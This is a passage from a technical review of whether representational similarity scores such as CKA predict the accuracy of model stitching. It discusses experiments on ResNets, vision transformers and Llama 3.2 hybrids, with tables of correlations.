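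| Test and networks | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes distance | Regression error | Direct-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, CIFAR-10 ResNet | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity, CIFAR-10 ViT | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity, SVHN ResNet | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity, SVHN ViT | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity, ImageNet ResNet | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
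| Sensitivity, ImageNet ViT | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity, CIFAR-10 ResNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Specificity, CIFAR-10 ViT | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Specificity, SVHN ResNet | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Specificity, SVHN ViT | 0.88 | 0.42 | – | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Specificity, ImageNet ResNet | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.68 | – | 0.96 |
| Specificity, ImageNet ViT | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

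One row appears to contain a copying error. The sensitivity results for SVHN ResNets are averages over four blocks. For one of those blocks, the supplement repeats four values from the specificity test on CIFAR-10 transformers, including their significance levels. Leaving that block out changes the averages by less than 0.02.

Accuracy under direct matching is the most consistent measure, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.98 in all twelve settings. Procrustes distance is much less reliable than Ding and colleagues found, and for SVHN transformers it has no significant relation to probe accuracy in the specificity test. Regression error also has no significant relation to probe accuracy for ImageNet ResNets, even though the accuracy of networks stitched using the same regressions correlates at 0.96. This is possibly because Balogh and Jelasity did not divide the error by the variance of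 the receiver's activations, so blocks with small activations may appear closer than they are.

The target is again probe accuracy, not stitched accuracy. This gives direct-matching accuracy an advantage over the other measures, because both depend on how well a network classifies the same images. Its high correlations show that two measures of task performance agree, which is less impressive than predicting performance from activations alone.

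The numbers do say something indirectly about whether CKA predicts stitched accuracy. Spearman's $\rho$ is an ordinary correlation between ranks, so if two measures have correlations $a$ and $b$ with the same third quantity, their correlation with each other is at least

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

In the specificity test on CIFAR-10 ResNets, CKA and direct-matching accuracy each have a correlation of 0.97 with the difference in probe accuracy. Their correlation with each other must therefore be at least 0.88. This minimum is 0.95 for ResNets on SVHN, 0.84 for ResNets on ImageNet, and between 0.56 and 0.61 for the three sets of transformers. Balogh and Jelasity do not report the correlations between CKA and direct-matching accuracy, but their results imply that blocks with higher CKA to the reference also tended to have higher stitched accuracy under direct matching.

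This is some of the better evidence in favour of CKA, but every comparison involves the same reference block, and we can't infer anything from it about task loss matching. Depth could also account for much of the agreement. Probe accuracy usually rises through a network, so any measure that falls steadily with distance from the best block will correlate well with accuracy. The sensitivity test has a similar weakness, because deleting more components makes the activations both less useful and less like the originals.

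Correlations are much weaker when the compared layers are at the same depth. For *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) compared the last hidden layers of networks that differed only in their random initialization, and correlated each measure with the difference in the networks' accuracy. In the examples they highlight, CKA had a correlation of 0.36 for ResNet-18, −0.06 for BERT and 0.27 for a network that classifies the nodes of a graph. Such networks differ little in accuracy, which makes any correlation harder to detect, but the contrast with values above 0.9 is large.

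### Layer position as a standard of similarity

Tests of whether a similarity score can find a layer's counterpart assume that layers in the same position perform the same function. Klabunde and colleagues point out that such a test is only as good as the assumption behind it, which needs a clear justification. Their benchmark checks whether similarity falls as layers within a network get further apart. They note that skip connections, which let activations bypass layers in both ResNets and vision transformers, could break this pattern, so they adjusted their test.

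The results of that check also depend heavily on the architecture. In BERT, the correlation between similarity and closeness of layers was 0.96 for CKA and 1.00 for PWCCA. In a ResNet-18, it was 0.87 for CKA but only 0.11 for PWCCA. PWCCA's poor results at identifying ResNet layers therefore do not necessarily extend to other architectures.

Some networks have layers with no unique counterpart. Kornblith and colleagues trained a convolutional network with eight times the usual number of layers, and more than half of its layers had activations very similar to those of the last layer. Linear probes stopped improving before the halfway point. Matching layer 50 of one such network to layer 60 of another is therefore not a meaningful mistake. Some of the failures on transformers may be of this kind, although Balogh and Jelasity's results do not show how far the chosen blocks were from the right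 ones.

Differences between random seeds can also matter. Ding and colleagues examined 100 copies of BERT that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The copies performed about equally on ordinary data, but their accuracy on sentences designed to defeat a common shortcut ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. Distances between their activations on ordinary data correlated with these differences in accuracy, at 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA. A low similarity score between the same layer in two networks may therefore reflect a real difference in behaviour.

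Matching a layer to itself avoids this problem, because the two layers are known to be identical. But even this test shows only that accuracy under task loss matching is a poor measure of similarity, not that the accuracy is wrong. Someone building a working network from parts of others can use a late source layer with an early receiver layer, however dissimilar their activations. Balogh and Jelasity make the related point that success in such applications need not come from similar representations. For this purpose, relying on a similarity score can rule out combinations that would have worked.

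Low accuracy under task loss matching is easier to interpret. Training can choose any affine map, even one that produces unusual activations, so if the stitched network still performs badly, the receiver probably cannot use what the source provides. Balogh and Jelasity therefore accept such failures as evidence that two layers are functionally different. For example, stitching the first ResNet block to the last gave a relative accuracy of 0.40, so no affine map that training found could replace the seven blocks in between. The inference is not certain, because training sometimes ends in a poor solution and a more flexible stitching layer might succeed.

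The strongest evidence against a similarity score would be a pair of layers with high similarity that fail to stitch even under task loss matching. Layer-matching tests are unlikely to find many such pairs in ResNets, because the blocks with the highest CKA are nearly always counterparts, which stitch well.

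## Stitching between models that rely on different information

Networks trained on the same task and images probably use many of the same features, so when they stitch well, shared information may or may not be the reason. Several groups have therefore stitched networks known to rely on different information. Many of these pairs stitch well, especially at late layers. Few of the studies measured similarity scores, so they show more about what stitched accuracy means than about how well a score predicts it.

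### Colour and shape

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, added coloured backgrounds to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In their test images, each digit always has the same background colour, so a network can classify them by either colour or shape. They trained ResNet-18s to use one or the other. A "digit network" learned to classify digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, where colour doesn't help. A "colour network" learned to classify the background colours of similar images, and a "patch network" learned to classify the colours of plain patches without digits. They trained a fourth network on images with both cues.

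They stitched each network to the digit network in both directions, using task loss matching on images whose colour and digit agree. The table gives accuracies on such images when the networks are joined before the first residual block, averaged over five training runs.

| Network | On its own | As source for the digit network | As receiver for the digit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
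| Digit | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Patch | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

The digit network exceeded its standalone accuracy of 97.8% when stitched to each source, and the same was true at the four later joins. Under the usual interpretation of stitching, this means that a network trained only on patches of colour is fully compatible with one that recognises digits by shape.

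The results also cast doubt on Bansal and colleagues' proposal to use stitching to decide which of two networks is better. The patch network and the digit network improve each other when stitched, so each would count as better than the other. Stitching the digit network to itself also improves it. These gains probably arise because the stitching layer trained on images in which colour and digit agree, while neither network had, so the layer could learn to exploit the agreement.

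A source may also pass on information that it doesn't use. The colour network might preserve the outline of the digit, which the digit network could then classify as usual. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues took a receiver trained on grey digits, then trained and tested the stitching layer only on plain colour patches, with each colour assigned to a digit class. Accuracy was 100% at every join, compared with 99% for the unmodified receiver on real digits. An untrained source gave equally high accuracy. Colour patches are so easy to separate that a linear probe on an untrained ResNet-18 classifies them perfectly at every layer.

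Neither design is conclusive alone. The first follows normal practice but can't rule out leaks. The second rules them out, but its stitched network no longer does the receiver's task.

Smith and colleagues estimated the rank of the activations just after the join, meaning the number of directions in which they vary appreciably. At some joins, sources that stitched equally well produced clearly different ranks, so the receiver was not processing their activations in the same way. The study did not measure CKA, SVCCA or any other similarity score.

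### Bird songs, repainted photographs and random noise

In their most extreme test, Smith and colleagues replaced the source network with random vectors. They drew ten, one per class, with the same shape as the activations the receiver takes as input, then made 6,000 noisy copies of each to train the stitching layer and 1,000 to test it. These clusters stitched fully into the digit network. Results were less consistent in VGG-19, which has no skip connections. Repeated attempts with its worst receiver gave accuracies between 40% and 80%.

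Smith and colleagues repeated the noise experiment with 1,000 clusters and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and also stitched ResNet-50s trained on different kinds of data. One learned from Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs repainted so that texture no longer reveals the class and a network must rely on shape. Another identified ten bird species from spectrograms, which are images of sound. In each case, they trained the stitching layer on the source's data. The last column shows the accuracy they required for a successful stitch, normally the receiver's accuracy on its own task.

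| Source | Receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the classifier | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet | 58.39% | 61.53% | 70.43% | 74.34% | 60.18% |
| Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet | 10.61% | 17.60% | 45.45% | 49.17% | 76.13% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Bird songs | 15.40% | 25.00% | 75.60% | 88.40% | 77.98% |
| Random clusters | ImageNet | 4.77% | 96.59% | 100% | 100% | 76.13% |

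The success of stitching just before the classifier is unsurprising, because stitching at the last hidden layer normally amounts to training a linear probe on the source. The accuracies fit this explanation. With the ImageNet source, the stitched model reaches 74.34%, close to the source's own 76.13%. With the Stylized ImageNet source, it reaches 49.17%, compared with 56.18% for the source alone, so this stitch preserves most of the source's accuracy even though it counts as a failure.

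The 96.59% for random clusters before the third block is more surprising, because the stitched activations must still pass through much of the receiver. Stitching them before the first block failed. Smith and colleagues suggest that longer training might have helped. It may also have failed because the stitching layer applies the same map at every image position and has only 64 channels there to separate 1,000 clusters.

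The required accuracies are somewhat arbitrary because they often come from a different task. For example, the bird-song network's 77.98% is its accuracy at recognising birds from their songs, and there is no reason to require the same accuracy for sorting photographs into ten classes.

### Why separate clusters are easy to stitch

Smith and colleagues think that these pairs stitch largely because the source's activations form well-separated clusters, whatever information produced them. A linear map can then move each cluster to where the receiver normally represents one of its own classes.

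Suppose that the source has ten neurons and that images with background colour $k$ give activations near $e_k$, the vector with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The receiver also has ten neurons. Its activations for digit $m$ are near $10e_m$, and its later layers choose the digit whose neuron is largest. If colour $k$ should count as digit $\pi(k)$, the stitching layer can be

$$T(a) = 10\sum_{k=1}^{10} a_k\, e_{\pi(k)}$$

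which sends $e_k$ to $10e_{\pi(k)}$. This works for every one of the $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways of pairing colours with digits. The clusters need not line up with the neurons either. An affine map can send ten cluster centres to any ten targets, provided that the centres don't all lie in a common eight-dimensional flat subspace. Ten random points in a space of hundreds of dimensions practically never do.

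Smith and colleagues confirmed that the pairing is arbitrary by stitching a network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. This worked at later layers, but accuracy often fell at early layers, as expected if the classes are not yet well separated there.

Stitching works less well when the clusters are noisier. If each source neuron in the ten-neuron example has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the stitched network makes almost no errors. At 0.25 its accuracy is about 98%, and at 0.5 it is about 67%. When Smith and colleagues doubled the noise in their random clusters, accuracy with an MNIST receiver fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. This drop was smaller than in the ten-neuron example because their clusters had many more dimensions in which to differ.

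Similarity scores can fail to detect that two networks rely on different cues. On images in which colour and digit agree, both networks in the noise-free example sort the images into the same ten groups, so CKA and regression fit are both 1. Each network could also have one more neuron that the receiver's later layers don't use. The source's extra neuron could encode the exact shade of the background, and the receiver's the thickness of the pen stroke. If these neurons are unrelated to each other and to the class, and each has as much variance as the ten class neurons together, CKA drops to 0.10 and regression fit to 0.50, but stitched accuracy stays at 100%.

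The experiments with different cues show that stitching can succeed without shared information. A similarity score that falls when networks encode different details may therefore wrongly predict failure. The experiments don't show that a high score wrongly predicts success. For late joins under task loss matching, the accuracy of a linear probe at classifying the source's activations is likely to be a better guide. Smith and colleagues similarly suggest measuring clustering directly instead of inferring it from stitched accuracy.

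### Inputs that the source cannot tell apart

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* proposes a stricter test, which asks whether the receiver also treats as alike the images that the source treats as alike. For each training image $x$, the researchers start with an image $x'$ of random noise and adjust its pixels for 200 steps to minimise

$$\frac{\|f_{\le i}(x') - f_{\le i}(x)\|}{\|f_{\le i}(x)\|}$$

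The generated image $x'$ has almost the same source activations as $x$ but can look completely different. They then train the stitching layer on the generated images, with the receiver's response to $x'$ as the target, and test it on ordinary images.

If the receiver responds to $x'$ as it does to $x$, the stitching layer learns much the same map as before. But if the source recognises cats by a coloured pixel, a generated "cat" may contain little more than a trace of that pixel, and the receiver will respond to it as it would to noise. The stitching layer then learns to map the source's cat activations to the receiver's response to noise, so it fails on real images.

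Training with true labels can't reveal this, because replacing $x$ with $x'$ changes neither the source's activations nor the label. The researchers used this training as a control and got about the same results with generated images as with ordinary ones, so the generated images had kept the class information that the source uses.

They measured how far the stitched network's class probabilities $h(x)$ agree with the receiver's own, $g(x)$:

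$$\frac{g(x)^{\mathsf T}h(x)}{\max\big(g(x)^{\mathsf T}g(x),\; h(x)^{\mathsf T}h(x)\big)}$$

If the receiver gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and the stitched network gives them 0.6 and 0.4, agreement is 0.71, even though both networks predict "cat".

The main experiment stitched four kinds of ResNet-18 into the same CIFAR-10 classifier, at nine points. The first was the classifier itself, and the second was a copy trained from a different random initialization. The third learned its features with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, before its final classifier was trained on labels. The fourth was trained on images with added pixels whose colour revealed the class, and it did only slightly better than chance on unaltered images. When stitching this fourth network, the researchers also added these pixels to the images, so that both networks had the cues they were trained on.

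With ordinary training images, all four sources reached high agreement at deep layers. With generated images, agreement fell more steeply for each successive source, and for the pixel-trained source it soon dropped to chance. The pattern was similar for VGG-16 and two sizes of vision transformer, and on a 100-class version of ImageNet. However, one check failed in the larger transformer, where training on the receiver's outputs did not recover the obvious solution when the source and receiver were the same network.

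Direct matching also gave a misleadingly good result for the pixel-trained source when it used ordinary images, even though it needs no labels. This makes sense because the pixel predicts the class, and the class predicts much of the receiver's activations at late layers, so a regression can predict those activations from the pixel. Regression fit has the same problem because it comes from the same regression, so a high value on images where two cues agree doesn't show that both networks use the same cue.

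Stitching layers can even learn to rely on a cue that is new to both networks. The researchers stitched a source network trained on ten ImageNet classes into the CIFAR-10 classifier, using images with class-specific pixels that were absent from both networks' training. They then shuffled the pixels between classes in the test images. Agreement fell under every objective, including direct matching, so the stitching layers had learned to rely on the pixels. Training on generated images greatly reduced the effect, often to almost nothing.

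### Matching all the later layers

The same experiments included the objective that matches the receiver's activations at every hidden layer from the join onwards. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, had introduced it a year earlier. If the receiver has $k$ layers and the join is at layer $j$, the 2026 version minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x \sum_{l=j}^{k-1} C_l\, \frac{\|\hat b_l(x) - b_l(x)\|}{\|b_l(x)\|}$$

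where $b_l(x)$ holds the receiver's activations at layer $l$, $\hat b_l(x)$ those of the stitched network, and the weights $C_l$ are equal by default. The term for $l = j$ is the direct-matching error, scaled by the size of the activations. The sum stops before the output, so the stitching layer never trains on class predictions.

In the ResNet-18 experiments, this objective gave about the same agreement as training on the receiver's outputs, and more than direct matching. Much of the error left by direct matching therefore appears to come from how the stitching layer is fitted, since a better map exists. But when the training images were ordinary, the new objective also failed to reveal that the pixel-trained source relied on different information.

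Athanasiadis and colleagues also stitched distant layers without using labels, and late sources again worked better with early receivers than early sources did with late receivers. Balogh and Jelasity had regarded this asymmetry as a reason to distrust task loss matching, but it can't come from the task loss alone, since it also appears without labels.

An appendix to the 2026 study compares this form of stitching with CKA on ordinary and generated images. With both measures, generated images revealed differences that did not appear with ordinary images, but the two measures could still disagree considerably on generated images. The researchers compared them layer by layer and did not calculate a correlation, so the appendix doesn't establish how well CKA predicts stitching.

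### Robust and ordinary networks

Adversarial training may also produce networks that rely on different information. It trains a network on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. This makes the network more robust to such changes but usually less accurate on unaltered images. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched robust and ordinary ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. One of the robust networks was 84.59% accurate on unaltered images and 56.66% accurate on adversarial examples, compared with 90.67% and 0% for an ordinary network.

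When the stitching layer was trained on unaltered images, robust and ordinary networks were compatible at every layer, with accuracy on such images staying between the accuracies of the two original networks. Accuracy under attack, however, vanished when an ordinary source was joined to the receiver beyond the first few layers. With a robust source and an ordinary receiver, it survived only when the networks were joined at late layers. Even two robust networks lost their robustness when joined in the first half, and so did a robust network stitched to itself. In that last case, the source and receiver activations are identical before stitching, so the loss must come from the stitching layer rather than a mismatch between them.

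Balogh and Jelasity then trained the stitching layer on adversarial examples. When both networks were robust, the stitched network stayed accurate on both clean and adversarial images. When one was robust and the other ordinary, it generally did not, except at late joins with a robust source and, to a lesser extent, at very early joins with a robust receiver. When training used only adversarial examples, some stitched networks put most images into a single class, which gives about 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes, even under attack.

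Balogh and Jelasity attributed the success at late joins to late activations forming clusters by class in any good classifier, an explanation that Smith and colleagues later developed. They supported it by stitching CIFAR-10 networks to networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and found that the last layers were interchangeable there too. They didn't measure similarity scores, but their results show that a single score can't predict every kind of stitched performance, because the same two layers may be compatible for unaltered images and incompatible under adversarial attack.

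The 2026 study revised the finding that robust and ordinary networks are compatible. With ordinary training images, the two kinds again stitched well on unaltered images. With generated images, agreement between them fell, while pairs of robust networks kept the highest agreement of any combination. This changes the conclusion about what the networks share, but the original accuracies stand, and a robust network can still be joined to an ordinary one to make a working classifier.

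The 2025 version includes a small check of CKA on such pairs. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched robust and ordinary networks at different depths, attacked the stitched networks, and used CKA to compare the last hidden layer of each with that of its receiver. With an ordinary source and a robust receiver, functional similarity declined from the sixth join onwards. CKA was also lowest at the last of these joins, but its other differences did not appear to predict functional similarity. Because they calculated CKA after stitching, this does not test whether the original activations could have predicted the outcome.

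In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) compared pairs of networks with the same level of robustness. On ImageNet, more robust pairs had more similar activations at the last hidden layer according to CKA, Procrustes distance and two other measures, but their predictions on ordinary images agreed less often. By CKA and Procrustes distance, activations were even more similar for images on which the two networks disagreed than for those on which they agreed. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classifiers, and retraining these made the predictions more alike. They did not stitch the networks, but retraining a linear classifier on fixed activations is close to stitching at the last hidden layer. Their result suggests that similar activations can be compatible even when the original networks' predictions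 differ. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class ImageNet, similarity measured by CKA and Procrustes distance did not rise significantly with robustness for ordinary images.

### Directions that do not affect behaviour

Stitching can also draw on parts of the source's activations that have no effect on what the source does. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, shows this by rotating each network's activations so that directions that affect behaviour are separate from those that don't. If $z_k$ are the source's rotated coordinates, a linear stitching layer sets a behaviourally relevant coordinate of the receiver to

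$$\sum_k x_k z_k$$

with weights $x_k$ that training is free to choose. The sum runs over all the source's coordinates, including irrelevant ones. A digit network that has learned to ignore background colour may therefore still supply colour to a receiver that needs it. The stitching layer also replaces the receiver's activations completely, so it only has to produce one set of activations that works for each required output. It can ignore all the other variation that the receiver's activations normally show.

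Grant's alternative learns one rotation per network and exchanges only the coordinates that are supposed to matter. It exchanges them in both directions between the networks, and also between different inputs to the same network, which discourages the use of irrelevant coordinates. Grant tested this on small recurrent networks that read a sequence of up to 20 objects and then produce one response per object. Stitching was almost perfect with a rank-2 matrix, while the exchange needed about four dimensions. An accurate stitched network may therefore use a simpler code than either of the original networks.

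Grant also compared the exchange with CKA and with representational similarity analysis, a related method that correlates two networks' tables of similarities between inputs. For the hidden states of a recurrent network and a small transformer trained to count, both scores were higher than the poor results of the exchange would suggest. The transformer recomputes the count at each step, so replacing its activations at a single step does not carry over a new count. These activations were fairly similar but not interchangeable, although the exchange is a more demanding test than ordinary stitching. For the networks' input layers, representational similarity analysis gave low scores even though the exchange succeeded. The low scores were partly due to rank correlation, and in a comparison of two recurrent networks they rose almost to the maximum with ordinary correlation.

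## Correlations between similarity scores and stitching across many layer pairs

The most direct test of whether similarity predicts stitching is to score the similarity of many pairs of layers, stitch each pair and correlate the results. Three studies from 2026 do at least part of this. Almudévar and Ortega related similarity scores to how well linear maps fit, and that fit to accuracy after stitching. Sanyal and colleagues correlated several similarity scores with the accuracy networks lose when stitched. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, used predicted similarity to choose which layers to stitch.

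### CKA and the fit of restricted maps

Almudévar and Ortega used 58 image classifiers with 14 architectures. They trained five fully connected and six convolutional designs on each of five datasets, ranging from MNIST to Tiny ImageNet, and added three ResNets pretrained on ImageNet. They compared layers only between networks of the same type and dataset, which gave 12,459 layer pairs.

The 12,459 comparisons are not all independent. The reported totals match only if each network is also compared with itself and every pair of different layers is counted twice, once in each direction. For example, the five fully connected designs have 21 layers in total, and 21² pairs on each of five datasets give the 2,205 comparisons listed for that type. By the same count, about 24% of all comparisons are between layers of a single network, and 353 compare a layer with itself. For both fit and accuracy,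 Almudévar and Ortega keep the lower value of the two directions, so each measure has at most 6,406 different values. The study also has only one network per architecture and dataset, so no pairs differ only in their random initialization.

For each pair, they fitted a rotation, a rotation with rescaling and an affine map. They compared the fit of the rotation with rescaling to three standard similarity scores. CKA accounted for 93.7% of the variation in this fit, representational similarity analysis (RSA) for 91.2% and SVCCA for 65.0%. They suggest that SVCCA did worse because it discards small principal components that the map can use.

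These figures come only from the fully connected networks. Almudévar and Ortega considered the comparison inconsistent for convolutional networks because a convolutional stitching layer preserves the spatial layout, which CKA and RSA ignore.

A close relation between CKA and this fit is unsurprising. For two equally wide layers, the best rotation with rescaling explains a share of variance equal to

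$$R^2_{\text{rot}} = \frac{\|B^{\mathsf T}A\|_*^2}{\|A\|_F^2\,\|B\|_F^2}$$

CKA's numerator is $\|B^{\mathsf T}A\|_F^2$, which is the sum of the squared singular values of $B^{\mathsf T}A$. The fit's numerator is the sum of those singular values, squared.

The relation need not hold for affine maps, which can stretch some directions more than others. In the two-neuron example with swapped variances, CKA is 0.02 and a rotation with rescaling has a fit of 0.04, but an affine map fits perfectly. Almudévar and Ortega do not report how closely CKA follows the affine fit, the fit that matters for ordinary direct matching.

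### Regression fit and stitched accuracy

They also trained stitching layers of all three kinds on the classification task. For each level of regression fit, they calculated how often relative accuracy exceeded 0.95. As the fit approached 1, accuracy almost always exceeded this threshold for all three kinds of map. But high accuracy was also common when the fit was low.

In these networks, a very high fit suggests that stitching will work, but a low fit is little evidence either way. The finding about high fits is more informative because the theorems guarantee accuracy only for an exact fit, and one can construct networks with a fit of 0.99 that stitch no better than chance. Such cases seem to be rare among the classifiers that Almudévar and Ortega trained. The finding about low fits agrees with the many earlier experiments in which dissimilar layers stitched well under task loss matching.

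Layer pairs with the highest similarity scores almost always stitch well, partly because the analysis includes pairs from the same network. When a layer is compared with itself, the identity map gives a fit of 1 and full accuracy. Neighbouring layers of one network may also be almost identical. Repeating the analysis using only pairs from different networks would show how much of the pattern remains.

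Almudévar and Ortega's two results together suggest that a CKA very close to 1 is a good sign in fully connected networks, since it usually means that a rotation with rescaling fits well, and an affine map fits at least as well. The results don't suggest anything comparable about a CKA of 0.6, and Almudévar and Ortega did not relate CKA directly to stitched accuracy.

Another experiment by Almudévar and Ortega shows why no single threshold can work for every task. They kept the networks they had trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, gave them new linear classifiers for the 20 broader groups that those classes form, and stitched them again. Relative accuracy on the broad groups was almost always at least as high as on the fine classes. The activations were the same in both tests, and so was every score that ignores labels. The same CKA or regression fit can therefore occur with adequate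 accuracy on one task and inadequate accuracy on another.

### The correlations reported for KLAS

Sanyal and colleagues had a practical aim. They wanted to join small and large pretrained networks into hybrids of intermediate size, so that a user could pick the most accurate one that a given device can run. The smaller network was always the source. An earlier method, SN-Net, by Pan, Cai and Zhuang (2023), uses simple rules for this. It joins networks that are next to each other in size, and pairs their blocks by position. KLAS replaces these rules with its probe-based score:

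$$\Gamma(i,j) = \frac{\Theta(P_i^f,\,P_j^g)}{\Theta(P_j^g,\,P_{j+1}^g)}$$

$\Theta$ is again the average KL divergence between two probes' predictions. If it is 0.3 between source block $i$ and receiver block $j$, and 0.1 between the receiver's blocks $j$ and $j+1$, the score is $0.3/0.1 = 3$. If the divergence between the receiver's two blocks is 0.6 instead, the score is $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$, and KLAS ranks this join as better.

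KLAS sorts the possible hybrids into bands by how much computation they require, with 20 bands in the main experiment. In each band, it keeps the join with the lowest score and any others whose scores are within 5% of it.

The main test used Swin transformers, which are vision transformers that process an image in stages of decreasing resolution. For each stitched network, Sanyal and colleagues subtracted its ImageNet accuracy from the receiver's and correlated this drop in accuracy with the similarity scores. They also used different scores to choose the joins, and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against compute, where a larger area is better. The table shows both sets of results, and a dash means they reported no value.

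| Score or rule | Pearson correlation with accuracy loss | Spearman correlation | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLAS score | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.895 |
| CKA averaged over classes | 0.51 | 0.46 | – |
| Mean squared error | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.756 |
| CKA | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.812 |
| KLAS score, shuffled labels | 0.19 | 0.16 | – |
| Loss of the source's probe | – | – | 0.802 |
| Direct-matching error | – | – | 0.764 |
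| SN-Net's rules | – | – | 0.835 |

Based on the Pearson correlations, the KLAS score accounts for 71% of the variation in accuracy loss, and CKA for 8%. If these numbers can be taken at face value, KLAS is a good predictor of stitched accuracy, but CKA is not.

Sanyal and colleagues report a positive correlation between CKA and accuracy loss, which is puzzling. The KLAS score and mean squared error are distances, so they should rise with the loss, but CKA is a similarity, so a useful CKA should fall as the loss rises. They define CKA in the usual way, but may have converted it into a distance without saying so. Otherwise, stitching more similar layers tended to lose more accuracy, and calculating CKA separately for each class, which they describe as an improvement, made it more misleading.

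Mean squared error is a weak baseline because it subtracts one network's activations from the other's without mapping between them, although the coordinates of separately trained networks are arbitrary. Direct-matching error would have been a fairer comparison, but the correlations don't include it. Using direct-matching error to choose the joins gave a worse result than using CKA or SN-Net's rules. The two kinds of test also rank the weaker scores differently, since mean squared error has a higher correlation than CKA but a smaller area.

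### Where the improvement came from

KLAS chooses which networks to join and which blocks to join within them. Most of its advantage over SN-Net on Swin came from the choice of networks. Swin comes in tiny, small and base versions, and SN-Net joins tiny to small and small to base. KLAS joined tiny directly to base because the KL divergence between their final outputs was the lowest, at 0.00024, compared with 0.0027 between tiny and small and 0.0046 between small and base. When Sanyal and colleagues restricted KLAS to the pairs of networks that SN-Net uses, the area was 0.842, compared with 0.835 for SN-Net. Block selection thus accounted for about 0.007 of the total improvement of 0.06.

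Comparing final outputs is useful, but it does not test whether similarity between hidden layers predicts stitching. The evidence for it also comes from few cases. In DeiT, another family of vision transformers, the output comparison favoured the same pairs as SN-Net's rule, and KLAS raised the area from 0.731 to 0.743.

When Sanyal and colleagues chose joins only by the lowest KL divergence between probes, the hybrids were worse than SN-Net's on both Swin and DeiT. They explain that joins with different receiver blocks are not directly comparable. But full KLAS both divides the divergence by the change in the next block and chooses joins within bands of compute, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two steps. The joins with the lowest divergence may have clustered in one part of the compute range, leaving the rest of the curve poorly covered.

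Using labels also gives the KLAS score an advantage over CKA and regression fit that is unrelated to how well it compares activations. Sanyal and colleagues argue that labels are essential, since retraining the probes on randomly shuffled labels reduced the correlation to 0.19. Adding class information to CKA raised its correlation. The shuffled-label test is not decisive, however, because a linear probe can learn almost nothing from random labels. Its outputs should therefore be nearly the same at every block, which makes the KLAS score a ratio of two very small numbers. Shuffling may thus remove all the information in the score, not just the class information.

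### Whether the networks stayed frozen

It is unclear whether the accuracies come from stitching in the strict sense, with both original networks frozen. Sanyal and colleagues write that their method requires fine-tuning only the stitching layer, but they also report results after fine-tuning the stitched network for 50 epochs. In another experiment, where the hybrids label every pixel of an image, the training procedure explicitly updates the Swin weights.

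If the classification experiments did the same, the correlation of 0.84 partly reflects how easily a hybrid can be retrained. This differs from stitched accuracy, since Bansal and colleagues found that retraining the receiver can hide the difference between a trained source and a random one. The reasoning behind the KLAS denominator also fits retraining better, because a frozen block cannot adapt to unfamiliar input, however much it normally changes the predictions.

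Sanyal and colleagues misdescribe some earlier work. They state that Balogh and Jelasity advocated task loss matching as the more reliable criterion, but Balogh and Jelasity argued for direct matching. Sanyal and colleagues also credit Csiszárik and colleagues with finding no correlation between CKA and stitched accuracy, but Csiszárik and colleagues did not calculate a correlation across different pairs of layers in their experiments.

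### The test on language models

Sanyal and colleagues also joined the 1-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter versions of the language model Llama 3.2. The probes predicted the next token instead of an image class. The rival method, ESTA, chose where to join the models by counting layers. After fine-tuning for ten epochs on 60% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions, the hybrids answered the remaining 40%. The scores measure how many words (ROUGE-1) and pairs of adjacent words (ROUGE-2) an answer shares with reference answers.

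| Hybrid | Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion parameters | ESTA | 0.576 | 0.304 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | KLAS | 0.593 | 0.337 |
| 2.7 billion parameters | ESTA | 0.631 | 0.353 |
| 2.6 billion parameters | KLAS | 0.645 | 0.379 |

KLAS did slightly better in both comparisons, with a slightly smaller network. Two comparisons cannot establish a correlation, and neither included CKA or regression fit. Word overlap is a rough measure of whether a model still works, since a false answer can share most of its words with a true one.

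### How depth can create or hide a correlation

Almudévar and Ortega, and Sanyal and colleagues, compared layers at many different depths, which can distort the correlation between CKA and stitching accuracy. CKA usually falls as two layers get further apart, and accuracy can also fall when the stitched network skips the layers between them. This can make the two correlate even if CKA contains no information about which networks are compatible.

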